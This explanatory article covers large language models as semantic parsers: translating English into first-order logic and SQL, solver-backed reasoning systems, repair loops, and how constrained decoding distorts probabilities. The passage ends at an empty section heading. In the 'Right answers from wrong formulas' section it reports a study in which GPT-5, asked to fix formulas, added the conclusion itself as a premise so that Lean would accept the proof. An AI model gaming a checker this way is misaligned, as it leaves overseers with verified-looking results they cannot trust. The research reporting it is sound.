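# Large language models as semantic parsers: turning sentences into logical forms and programs, and the limits of testing literal meaning

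## What semantic parsing is, and what literal and pragmatic meaning are

Semantic parsing translates a sentence in an ordinary language, such as English, into a formal expression of its meaning that a computer can execute or reason with. This expression is usually called a logical form, and it can be a formula of logic, a database query or a piece of program code. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) gives the example of the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?", which a parser should translate into max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), the largest number that is both prime and below ten. Semantic parsing covers only understanding the question, which a person can do without knowing the answer. Other software does the calculation or lookup that produces the answer, in this case 7.

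### A sentence in logic

"Every student passed some exam" is an example from Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the translation of English into first-order logic. First-order logic is the standard formal language for describing individual things, their properties and the relations between them. In it, the sentence becomes:

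∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

The upside-down A means "for every", and x stands for any individual thing. Student(x) means "x is a student", and the arrow means "if … then". The backwards E means "there is at least one", the wedge ∧ means "and", and Passed(x, y) means "x passed y". The whole formula means that for every x, if x is a student, then there is at least one y such that y is an exam and x passed y. The "if" is necessary because "for every x" covers everything, including chairs and exam papers, but the claim is only about students.

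A formula is true or false of a particular situation. Suppose there are two students, Ana and Ben, and two exams, logic and algebra. Ana passed logic and Ben passed algebra. For each student there is an exam that the student passed, so the formula is true. If Ben had failed both exams, it would be false.

Student, Exam and Passed form the formula's signature: the list of predicate, function and constant names that a formula may use. (Predicates name properties and relations, constants name individuals such as Ana, and functions lead from one thing to another, as from a person to that person's height.) A computer attaches no meaning to these names. Put P, Q and R in their place and every deduction goes through as before; the link to students and exams exists only for the people who chose the words. The choice itself is fairly free. Brunello and colleagues give two more formulas for the same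 sentence:

∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

The version with PassedSomeExam combines the exam and the passing into one property, so it cannot record which exam anybody passed. The version with grades includes the mark g that student x received in exam y, which would matter if the next sentence in the document were about marks. Brunello and colleagues count all three formulas as correct.

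### A question in SQL

SQL is the most common language for querying databases, which store facts in tables of rows and columns. Lee, Gottschlich and Roth (2021), in *Toward Code Generation*, print a query for the request "I'd like to book a flight from San Diego to Toronto". With its abbreviations renamed for easier reading, it runs:

```
SELECT DISTINCT f.flight_id
FROM flight f,
     airport_service dep, city dep_city,
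     airport_service arr, city arr_city
WHERE f.from_airport = dep.airport_code
  AND dep.city_code = dep_city.city_code
  AND dep_city.city_name = 'san diego'
  AND f.to_airport = arr.airport_code
  AND arr.city_code = arr_city.city_code
  AND arr_city.city_name = 'toronto';
```

SELECT DISTINCT f.flight_id means "list the flight_id of each f, without repeats". FROM names the tables to search and gives each a nickname, so that f stands for a row of the flights table and dep for a row of the table that records which airport serves which city. Two of the tables appear twice because the query looks up both a departure city and an arrival city. WHERE introduces the conditions. The equals sign requires two entries to match, AND requires all the conditions to hold, the quotation marks enclose the exact text to look for, and the semicolon ends the query. The whole query means "list every flight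 whose departure airport serves San Diego and whose arrival airport serves Toronto".

The result is a list of flights, although the traveller wanted to book one. Liang similarly notes that when a person in Boston says they would like to go to Portland, the logical form a booking system needs is a set of flights between the two cities, which is less than the sentence's full meaning. The designers of an application decide how much of a sentence's meaning its logical forms keep.

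### What the formal side is for

Logical forms can be used to prove conclusions as well as to run queries. A theorem prover is a program that derives consequences from formulas by fixed rules. Given the exam formula and Student(ana), it derives that Ana passed some exam. Such programs are reliable, and a person can check each step, but they accept only exact formulas. Brunello and colleagues point to several studies in which a language model wrote the formulas and a prover or similar tool did the reasoning. The combination did better on multi-step logic problems than the model alone.

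Logical forms can also trigger actions. Liang's example is "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow", which becomes a command to calendar software. *Practical Semantic Parsing for Spoken Language Understanding* (Damonte, Chung and Goel, 2019) used one framework for both question answering and spoken requests to a voice assistant, partly on commercial data. A wrong translation of such a request does more harm than a wrong answer on a screen, because the software carries out the wrong action.

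### From hand-written grammars to language models

Programmers wrote the rules of the first systems by hand. LUNAR answered questions about a database of moon rocks. SHRDLU answered questions about a toy world of blocks and moved the blocks on command. It could handle a request to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in a box. Each system's rules covered only one small subject and often failed when people phrased things in new ways.

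The theory came from the logician Richard Montague, who saw "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians" (*Universal grammar*, 1970). His method rests on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) illustrates it with "John walks and sings". If "walk" stands for the set of all walkers and "sing" for the set of all singers, then "walk and sing" stands for the overlap of the two sets, and the sentence is true if John is in the overlap. It follows that John walks. Montague translated English into logic only as a convenience. Two formulas that are true in exactly the same situations served equally well, and neither was *the* logical form of the sentence.

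From the 1990s researchers let programs learn the rules from examples. An influential method came from Zettlemoyer and Collins, in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (presented in 2005 and posted online in 2012). Their training data paired questions with formulas, for instance "what states border texas" with

λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas)

where λx reads "the set of all x such that". Nothing in the data showed which word went with which symbol. The program began by guessing. It paired every run of words in a question with every fragment of meaning that it could cut out of the formula, which for questions about US geography produced about 394 guesses per question, many of them absurd ("borders" as a name for Idaho, say). It then searched for the best-scoring way to get from the question to the right formula, kept only the guesses which that route used, adjusted their weights, and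 repeated the cycle. About five guesses per question survived.

The weights also let such a parser choose between competing analyses by ranking them by probability, as when "New York" could name a city or a state. In Liang's example, a grammar lets "largest" mean either maximum or, wrongly, minimum. If training has given the maximum rule a weight of 1 and the minimum rule −1, the correct analysis gets a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹), about 0.88, and the wrong one gets about 0.12.

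Zettlemoyer and Collins trained their parser on 600 geography questions and tested it on 280 new ones. It produced no formula for about one question in six, but 96% of the formulas it did produce were entirely correct, so it parsed 79% of the whole test set correctly. It typically failed on questions like "Through which states does the Mississippi run", because its learned lexical entries did not let "run" combine with a "through" at the front of the sentence.

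Neural networks removed the need for much of the grammar. In the designs that became common around 2016, an encoder network turned the sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder network wrote out the logical form symbol by symbol, much as a translation program writes French. *A Survey on Semantic Parsing from the perspective of Compositionality* (2020) notes that engineers no longer had to supply a lexicon or decide which features of a sentence mattered. Lee and colleagues note that these networks make weaker use of how large meanings are built from small ones, a principle built into the rule-based parsers.

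Large language models are the latest step in semantic parsing, though they did not start out as parsers. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole string. For example, if a model gives "Mia" a probability of 0.01 as an opening, "is" a probability of 0.2 after "Mia", and "tall" a probability of 0.05 after "Mia is", then "Mia is tall" has a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.0001. Training on enormous amounts of text, including program code, makes these estimates good enough that a model will often continue an English sentence with its logical form, either on request (prompting) or after further training on examples (fine-tuning). A model can also use the same multiplication to assign a probability to each of several candidate translations, including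 ones that somebody else has written.

### Literal meaning, ambiguity, vagueness and pragmatic meaning

The literal meaning of a sentence is what its words and grammar convey on their own. For "Some athletes smoke", it is ∃x (Athlete(x) ∧ Smokes(x)), which means that at least one athlete smokes. This is true whether one athlete smokes or all of them do.

Some sentences have more than one literal meaning, and these are ambiguous. "Every student passed some exam" is one of them. The formula given earlier allows each student a different exam, but the sentence can also mean that there was one particular exam which everybody passed:

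∃y (Exam(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x, y)))

In words, there is at least one y such that y is an exam and, for every x, if x is a student, then x passed y. Only the order of "every" and "some" has changed, but that can change whether the formula is true. If Ana passed logic and Ben passed algebra, the different-exams formula is true and the one-exam formula is false. Each of these meanings is an interpretation of the sentence. The signature with PassedSomeExam cannot express the one-exam interpretation because it has no way to refer to individual exams. People often discard interpretations without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which nobody takes to mean that the same person is in every accident.

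A vague word, of which "tall" is the standard example, has no sharp boundary, so in borderline cases it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Mia is tall" is commonly written as height(mia) > θ, where θ is a threshold that the word leaves open. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws this threshold from a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so "tall" applies to a person of 175 cm with probability about 0.16, 180 cm with probability 0.5, and 185 cm with probability about 0.84. Its entry also classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which one word has a great many precise meanings. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* keeps the two apart, which is more useful for semantic parsing because one can list the interpretations of the exam sentence and write a formula for each, but can't list every possible threshold for "tall".

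The threshold a listener settles on depends on who Mia is. In *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023) ask how a listener interprets "Mia is tall" when the listener knows that Mia plays in the WNBA, the American women's professional basketball league, or that Mia is three years old. The words and the formula, with its open θ, are the same in both cases, but the heights that come to mind differ by nearly a metre. The pragmatic meaning is what the listener takes the speaker to mean, given the context and what else the speaker could have said. For "Mia is tall", it is a range of heights, some more likely than others. The precise phrase "taller than 173 cm" rules out every height up to 173 cm, whereas "tall" rules out none and only makes greater heights more probable.

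Pragmatic meaning includes much more than how people interpret vague words. The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to study it systematically. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party. She answers, "I have to work," and Alan understands that she is not going, though her words don't literally mean that. Similarly, most listeners conclude from "Some athletes smoke" that not all athletes do. John Stuart Mill had already explained such inferences in 1867, in a passage that *Saying, meaning, and implicating* reprints. He reasoned that if the speaker could have made the stronger claim, the speaker would probably have made it. The conclusion is not part of the literal meaning, because a speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction. It also depends on the conversation. If someone asks "Do you know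 whether all athletes smoke?", the same sentence suggests that the speaker does not know.

The usual test of a semantic parser pairs each sentence with a single reference answer, the logical form that the test's makers count as correct, and checks the parser's output against it. Lipkin and colleagues observed in 2023 that evaluations of language models as semantic parsers had mostly kept to literal uses of language. Even for literal sentences, a single answer can be hard to justify. A reference answer for "Every student passed some exam" has to settle on one interpretation and one signature, the set of symbols the logical form can use. For "Mia is tall", it would have to give a number for θ, the height above which someone counts as tall, and some sensible listener would have chosen a different number. Most tests assume that a sentence has one correct translation, so they can mark other reasonable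 translations wrong.

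## How a language model turns a sentence into a formal expression

Most of a modern semantic parser is ordinary software built around a language model. The software assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, checks the output and requests a correction if the check fails. It then runs the result in a database, a theorem prover or, for probabilistic programs (code that describes uncertain quantities), an inference engine. The model only continues the prompt, so much of the skill in building a parser lies in making the right formula the most probable continuation.

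### One problem from prompt to answer

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, built a system of this kind for logic problems, one of which is about the viewing habits of somebody called Karen. Here is a prompt for it, shortened and lightly reworded, with the exam sentence as its worked example:

```
Translate the problem into first-order logic.
List the predicates you need, then write the formulas.
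Allowed symbols: ∀ ∃ ¬ ∧ ∨ → ↔

Example
Every student passed some exam.
∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

The problem has three premises. If a Netflix show is popular, Karen binge-watches it. Karen downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show, and Karen does not download it.

Statement to test
"Black Mirror" is popular.
```

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "if and only if". The opening lines give the task and the grammar of the output, and the example shows the pattern to follow. Pan and colleagues used one to five examples per prompt and wrote each formula next to its sentence. These examples change which text is likely to come next, but the model isn't trained on them. Giving examples this way is called few-shot prompting or in-context learning.

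GPT-4 continued with a list of predicates, each with a gloss such as "x is popular", and then these formulas:

```
∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x))
∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))
NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror)

To test: Popular(blackMirror)
```

The software passes the formulas to Prover9, a theorem prover, which tries to prove either the tested formula or its negation. Here it can prove the negation. Karen does not download "Black Mirror", so by the download formula it cannot be both a Netflix show and something she binge-watches. It is a Netflix show, so she does not binge-watch it. She would if it were popular, so it is not popular, and the answer is "false". If Prover9 could prove neither formula, the answer would be "uncertain".

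### The founding method: paraphrase into restricted English

GPT-4 could write logic on request, but GPT-3, the strongest model researchers could readily use in 2021, was much better at English than at logic. In *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021) therefore had GPT-3 paraphrase each sentence into a restricted English, which a fixed grammar then converted into the logical form. For example, when a user asks which January 2nd meetings Alice is attending, the model writes "meeting whose date is jan 2 and whose attendee is alice". The grammar pairs each permitted phrase with a fragment of code, so a program can turn this wording into a query that filters the list of meetings by date and then by attendee.

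The system chose examples separately for each prompt. Given "how long is the weekly standup", it would include a stored question such as "when is the weekly standup" with its paraphrase, "start time of weekly standup". It ranked the stored questions by the probability GPT-3 assigned to the new question when it followed each one, and kept up to 20. During generation, it used constrained decoding, which blocks every token the grammar does not allow.

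Shin and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, with far fewer examples than earlier parsers needed:

| Dataset | Task | GPT-3 with few examples | Best listed system with full training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | Database questions in eight subject areas | 63–86%, from 200 examples per area | 65–88%, from 640–3,535 per area |
| Break | Splitting a question into simple steps | 32%, from 1,000 | 42%, from 44,321 |
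| SMCalFlow | Requests about events, weather, places and people | 32%, from 300 | 73%, from 133,821 |

The SMCalFlow gap is partly because Shin and colleagues left out the earlier turns of each conversation. These scores are for a model from 2020 and are now of historical interest. They showed that a developer with a few hundred examples could build a usable parser for a narrow subject.

On a sample of Overnight's calendar questions, GPT-3 scored 82% when it wrote restricted English and 68% when it wrote the logical form directly. Asked for meetings that Alice does not attend, it wrote the correct paraphrase, "meeting whose attendee is not alice". In the logical form, it wrote = instead of !=, which means "is not equal to", and so selected the meetings that Alice does attend. It also added an unrequested condition that the meeting be important. Shin and colleagues guess that GPT-3 was more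 likely to copy the word "not" than to produce the unfamiliar symbol.

### Why training on code helped

Shin and Van Durme (2021), in *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code*, repeated the experiment with Codex, a relative of GPT-3 whose training data included code from GitHub. On 100 calendar questions, Codex scored 86% with either restricted English or the logical form, while GPT-3 scored 81% with restricted English and 68% with the logical form. On the full Overnight test, Codex averaged 78.5% with restricted English and 75% with the logical form.

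Their explanation is that the logical forms in these datasets resemble code, with nested function calls, named arguments and matching brackets. The languages were specific to the datasets and similar to Lisp, which is uncommon on GitHub, so Codex must have carried over a general grasp of such structures. Code also contains comments in which programmers say in English what the next lines do, and a comment paired with its code is close to a training example for semantic parsing. This does not explain everything, since Codex was also slightly better at restricted English, though the difference, 86% against 81%, is only five questions.

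Developers could therefore skip the work of writing a restricted English for every application. Logic-LM and most later systems prompt the model to write the formal language directly.

### Choosing what goes into the prompt

A model that writes SQL also needs the database schema, the list of tables and columns, which serves as the signature. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, give the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?" and a table called Orders. The answer is:

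```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
```

COUNT(*) counts the rows. The question alone doesn't show that the table has a column called year; another database might store only a full date and need a different condition.

Later systems also choose their worked examples more carefully. Questions about different subjects can need the same kind of query, as "How many orders came from Texas?" and "How many patients came from Ohio?" do, and questions that share every noun can need quite different ones. DAIL-SQL therefore hides subject-specific words before it compares questions. It also drafts a query and looks for stored queries with the same structure. For translation into logic, Brunello and colleagues describe a method that stores sentences the model previously got wrong and retrieves those closest to the new sentence. Good examples mainly prevent errors of form, such as a missing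 grouping step, but they cannot show the model what a particular database contains.

Another approach splits the task, so that the model first chooses the symbols and then writes the formula. DIN-SQL uses one prompt to pick the relevant tables, columns and values, another to judge how complex the question is, another to write the query and a last one to review it. The split makes sense because choosing symbols is often the harder half. Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025), in *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, measured this with Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters that they had trained on pairs of sentences and formulas. They counted an output as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference answer, after aligning predicate names with similar spellings:

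- When the model chose its own predicates, it scored 55%.
- Given the reference answer's predicates, mixed with distractors from five other formulas, it scored 69%.
- When a separately trained step predicted the list of predicates, the score fell to 39%.

Splitting the task helps only if the symbols are well chosen, and a bad list of symbols is worse than no list. The gain from a correct list also overstates how much better the model understood the sentences. The dataset has about 63,000 distinct predicate names for about 50,000 sentences, and the list reveals how the reference answer divides each sentence into predicates. Someone who wrote PassedSomeExam(x) for the exam sentence would fail this test despite understanding the sentence. Current chat models do well when the test avoids such problems. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) found strong translation skills under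 a protocol designed to rule out memorisation and superficial pattern matching.

### Training the model on the task

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights using pairs of sentences and logical forms. It is good at teaching conventions, including bad ones. One of the datasets that Vossel and colleagues used translates "A pineapple is a fruit with spiky skin" as

∃x (Pineapple(x) ∧ Fruit(x) ∧ SpikySkin(x))

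which says only that at least one spiky-skinned pineapple exists. Their model wrote the general claim about all pineapples, which they credit to a different dataset in the training mix that handles such sentences properly.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score outputs, and SQL queries can be scored by running them on a database. Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, a model by the data company Snowflake, received 1 point for a query that returned the same result as the reference query, 0.1 for one that ran but returned something else, and 0 for one that failed. The training method compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same question. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The average is 0.3, so their relative scores are +0.7, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3, and training makes the successful query more probable and the others less so. This penalizes errors of meaning as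 well as grammar, but only if they change the result on the training database, since a wrong query that happens to return the right rows still earns the full point.

### Checking, repairing and exploring

The easiest check is to run the output. If the prover or database rejects it, the software puts the faulty text and the error message into a new prompt that requests a correction. It repeats this until the output runs or it reaches the limit on attempts. Many such errors are small mistakes in an unfamiliar grammar. In an example from *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025), ChatGPT wrote "-not" in a logic programming language that has two kinds of negation and forbids combining them in this way.

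Pan and colleagues measured the effect of repair on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts. Repair raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy among those that ran went from 80.4% to 79.9%. Across the 204 problems, 12 more translations ran and about nine more gave the right answer, but the number that ran and gave a wrong answer rose from about 32 to 35. Solver messages could not help with these, because the solver reported no errors for them. *LOGIC-LM++* (2024), a follow-up by other researchers, likewise notes that repeated repair barely improved the quality of Logic-LM's formulas.

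The schema of a large database may not fit in the prompt, and the model then fills the gaps with plausible names. Running the finished query comes too late to prevent this, so agents query the database before they answer. Dave and colleagues describe TRUST-SQL, an agent that starts with no schema. It lists tables, inspects columns and samples rows, then has to commit to a set of tables, columns and links between them before writing any SQL. Finally, it runs the query to check it. References to tables or columns that don't exist accounted for 26.4% of the failures of a basic version, 14.2% once execution feedback was added and 2.8% with the commitment step.

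The table shows which errors these checks can find.

| Error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken grammar | One bracket too many | The prover's or database's error message |
| One name in two roles | Summer(July4) alongside Loves(Alex, Summer) | The prover's error message |
| Invented column | order_year, when the column is year | The database's error message, or a look at the schema beforehand |
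| Value in the wrong form | state = 'California', when the table stores 'CA' | An empty result, which is only a hint, or a look at the stored values |
| Lost negation | = in place of != | Nothing in the software; the query runs normally |
| Wrong quantifier | "Some pineapple" for "every pineapple" | Nothing in the software; the formula is valid |

Finding the errors in the last two rows requires comparing the formula with the sentence. In one method, CLOVER, the model writes several candidate formulas and a solver checks whether they are equivalent. If two are not, the solver produces a situation in which one is true and the other false, and the model chooses the formula that fits the sentence. For Karen's downloads, the situation might be a Netflix show that she downloads but does not binge-watch, which "if and only if" rules out and a plain "if" allows. Other systems translate the formula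 back into English and look for differences. All of these methods still depend on a language model's judgement. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese reasoning benchmark that uses a solver to compute its answers, combines translations by two independent models with several rounds of auditing and review by human experts.

### What a solver adds

Handing the formulas to a solver helps most when a problem needs many steps of deduction. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) prompted models with eight worked examples, sampled ten translations of each problem, ran them through the theorem prover Prover9 and took the most common answer. They compared this with chain of thought, in which the model reasons in English before it answers. On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated problems, GPT-4 reached 98.3% with the prover, 26 points above chain of thought, and its accuracy stayed high however long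 the proof was. In a control, the model wrote the formulas but had to work out the answer itself. It did no better than when it answered directly, so the gain came from the prover rather than from writing the formulas.

On FOLIO, whose sentences are more natural, the advantage disappeared. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the prover-based system answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, against 81% for chain of thought. But it gave such answers less often and found only 60% of the true and false cases, against 75%, usually because information was lost in the formulas. From "when a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge" and the fact that Harry read *Walden*, the prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula included the fact that Harry is a person.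 In another problem, GPT-4 combined "Nazi", "German" and "politician" into one predicate, so the prover could not derive that the man was German.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and the case for translating a whole problem at once is now more mixed. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, reran the older methods on five current models, mostly lightweight versions. The table gives average accuracy in percent. ProverQA is a set of problems that need six to nine reasoning steps.

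| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 80.0 | 65.4 | 83.2 |
| Chain of thought | 80.9 | 65.0 | 87.0 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 64.8 | 96.4 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 73.9 | 81.6 |
| Canoğlu and Qara's method | 88.4 | 78.8 | 96.8 |

When a model translates a whole problem, one wrong formula can ruin the result. If each sentence has a 98% chance of being translated correctly and errors are independent, the model translates every sentence correctly in 90% of 5-sentence problems but only 68% of 19-sentence problems. ProofWriter problems average about 19 premises, so LINC's high scores there suggest that short, computer-generated sentences are very easy to translate.

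Canoğlu and Qara avoid the problem by checking one step at a time. The model writes a proof in English, citing the premises or earlier steps that each step relies on. The software translates each step separately, and Prover9 keeps only the steps that logically follow. If the model's own verdict is "true" or "false", it is kept. If the verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the premises and the surviving steps. Across all the tests, this changed 326 answers from wrong to right and 19 from right to wrong. Models often had the necessary facts but did not reach the conclusion.

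The choice of solver also matters. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compared a constraint solver with one for answer set programming, a language designed for rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly, unless they are penguins". On one benchmark of such rules, the same approach scored 92.9% with answer set programming and 35.8% with the constraint solver. The model alone scored 59.0%, and guessing would score 33.3%. A model can therefore do worse with a solver whose language doesn't suit the problem than with no solver. The constraint solver did better on puzzles with many constraints, which are also where models most need help. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) still found severe gaps in frontier models' combinatorial reasoning.

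### Right answers from wrong formulas

A solver guarantees that its answer follows from the formulas, but this is of little use if the formulas do not match the text. A correct final answer does not prove that they do. For example, GPT-4's download formula in the Karen problem applies to everything, so it implies that Karen never downloads anything except Netflix shows. The sentence is more naturally read as a claim about Netflix shows alone. The answer is still right because the proof does not use the extra claim. It would also be right if GPT-4 had replaced ↔ with a one-way arrow from binge-watching to downloading, even though that would lose half of the sentence's meaning. With the arrow pointing the other way, the prover would have returned "uncertain".

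A system can correctly answer "uncertain" even when its translation is wrong, because leaving out a vital premise usually leads to that answer. On a test with equal numbers of true, false and uncertain cases, a system that left out every premise would still score a third.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for such mismatches in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models translated 303 problems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When a model wrote the formulas and the proof together, 87% to 99% of its outputs passed Lean's checks, and its true-or-false answers were right 94% to 98% of the time under neutral instructions. Kim and colleagues found little sign that the models distorted formulas to make a proof work. But when the models had to fix the formulas before proving the result, GPT-5 added a premise that was not in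 the fixed set in 107 of 909 runs. In most of these runs the new premise was the conclusion itself, which Lean accepts because any statement follows from itself.

Additions of this kind are easy to catch by comparing the formulas before and after. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to find because they were already in the translation. In one problem, the conclusion was about a design *by* Max, but the model wrote a formula about designs that Max *adores*. It noted the substitution in its reasoning, then answered "true" when the correct answer was "false". Lean could not detect the error, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used to judge the translations missed it.

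## Forcing valid output, and what it does to the model's probabilities

Asking a model to repair a broken query takes another round of generation. Constrained decoding prevents broken queries by blocking, at each step, every token that would make the output invalid. Shin and colleagues used it to keep GPT-3 within their restricted English, and many commercial and open-source tools now offer it. It also changes the relative probabilities of the valid outputs, which matters to anyone who relies on them.

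### One step of constrained decoding

Suppose a model is answering the question about orders in 2023 and has written

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE
```

The Orders table has two columns, year and state. For the next token, the model gives order_year a probability of 0.60, year 0.25, state 0.05 and everything else 0.10 in total. The decoding software then does the following:

1. It checks the text so far against the grammar and the schema, and finds that a column of Orders must come next.
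2. It lists the tokens that fit. This is the allowed set, here year and state.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
4. It divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, 0.30, so that they add up to 1 again. This is renormalisation. The column year now has a probability of 0.83 and state has 0.17.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

The first two steps are the hardest to do quickly. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) explain in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* that, for a simple pattern such as a date, the software can use a finite automaton, a chart with a fixed number of states that shows what may follow each one. Nested brackets also require a stack, a memory of which brackets are still open. Another complication is that a model's tokens do not line up with the units of the grammar. One token may contain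 both the bracket that opens a function call and the brace that opens its first argument.

The mask ensures that any finished output is valid, but not that the output finishes, since a model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of space. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, tested this on function calls limited to 128 tokens. Ordinary masking left nearly 5% of the calls in JSON, a common data format, invalid. A stricter mask, which allows a token only if the output can still finish within the limit, left none invalid.

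### PICARD and the gain for SQL

The best-known early system for SQL is PICARD, by Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021). They fine-tuned T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on Spider, a benchmark that tests models on English questions about databases they did not see in training. At each step, PICARD takes the few most probable tokens, tries to parse the query with each one added, and rejects any that make the parse fail.

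Some checks test whether the names in a query exist in the database. When asked for the email, cell phone and home phone of each professional, a T5 model wrote the column cell_phone instead of cell_number. Other checks test whether the parts of the query fit together. For "What are the makers and models?", the model chose the table car_makers, and PICARD rejected the query because no table in it had a model column.

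PICARD cut the share of T5-3B's queries that failed to run from 12% to 2%. Execution accuracy, the share that returned the same result as the reference query, rose from 74.4% to 79.3%. So roughly half of the additional queries that ran were right, and the rest gave a wrong answer. The average time per query rose from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds. Checking queries only once they were finished helped much less, because the search had often dropped the valid alternatives by then.

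The gain shrinks as models improve. *Importance of Synthesizing High-quality Data for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2022) reports that PICARD added 4 points to T5-3B's exact-match score, but only 1.6 points after the model had trained on additional synthetic examples. Neither a mask nor a database's error messages catch a lost negation or a wrong quantifier.

PICARD does not renormalise. It uses beam search, which extends several partial queries in parallel and returns the one with the highest score, and the tokens that pass its checks keep their original scores. Software that draws tokens at random needs probabilities that add up to 1, so it has to renormalise, which causes the side effect.

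### Why masking shifts the probabilities

Dang and colleagues show the effect with binary strings of length three. Suppose a model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each position, so all eight strings have probability 1/8. If the string must contain exactly one 1, only 001, 010 and 100 are valid. They are equally likely, so each should have probability 1/3 under the constraint.

A valid string can start with 0 or 1, so with masking, each first digit has a probability of 1/2. After a 1, both remaining digits must be 0, so 100 gets the entire 1/2. After a 0, the second digit can be 0 or 1, so 001 and 010 get 1/4 each.

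The general rule is that masking divides a string's original probability by the allowed share at every step, meaning the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens:

masked probability = original probability ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Z₁ is the allowed share at the first step, Z₂ at the second, and so on.

| String | Original probability | Allowed share at each step | Masked probability | Deserved |
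|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Each forced digit doubles a string's masked probability, and 100 has two forced digits while the other strings have one. If the model gives nearly all its probability to allowed tokens at every step, masking changes almost nothing.

To get the deserved probabilities, the software has to weight each allowed token y by the probability that the output will still end validly if the model continues freely after it. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call this quantity expected future grammaticality. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call it future validity and write it Φ. The true conditional probability of y is then

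p(y) × Φ(y) ÷ the sum of p(y′) × Φ(y′) over all allowed tokens y′

where p is the model's own probability, given the text so far. In the example, Φ is 1/2 after an opening 0, because two of the four possible endings contain exactly one 1. After an opening 1, it is 1/4. The weights are 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so the string should start with 0 two thirds of the time. Since 001 and 010 split that equally, all three strings get 1/3. Ordinary masking amounts to setting Φ to 1 for every allowed token. Nie and colleagues prove that this is exact only when Φ is the same for all of them.

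Computing Φ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid endings, and their number grows exponentially with length. For simple statistical models, a program can reuse partial sums, but a language model's probability for each token depends on all the text before it, so a sum computed after one opening can't be reused after another. Nie and colleagues also prove that the problem is #P-hard for grammars in general, even if the model ignores context, so researchers do not expect to find a fast general method.

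Another way to get the right proportions is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs. This is impractical for a strict grammar. When Nie and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for balanced brackets, the probability of a valid string was about one in ten million.

Real models show the same distortion as the coin-tossing model. Park and colleagues prompted Mixtral to "generate a binary string that ends with a 1", which it does about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. Under the mask, only 30% of the outputs ended with a 1. Mixtral started with 0 about half the time, and could then only write 00000. In Nie and colleagues' tests on JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, masking put between 17% and 68% of Qwen3-8B's probability on the wrong outputs.

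### When it matters

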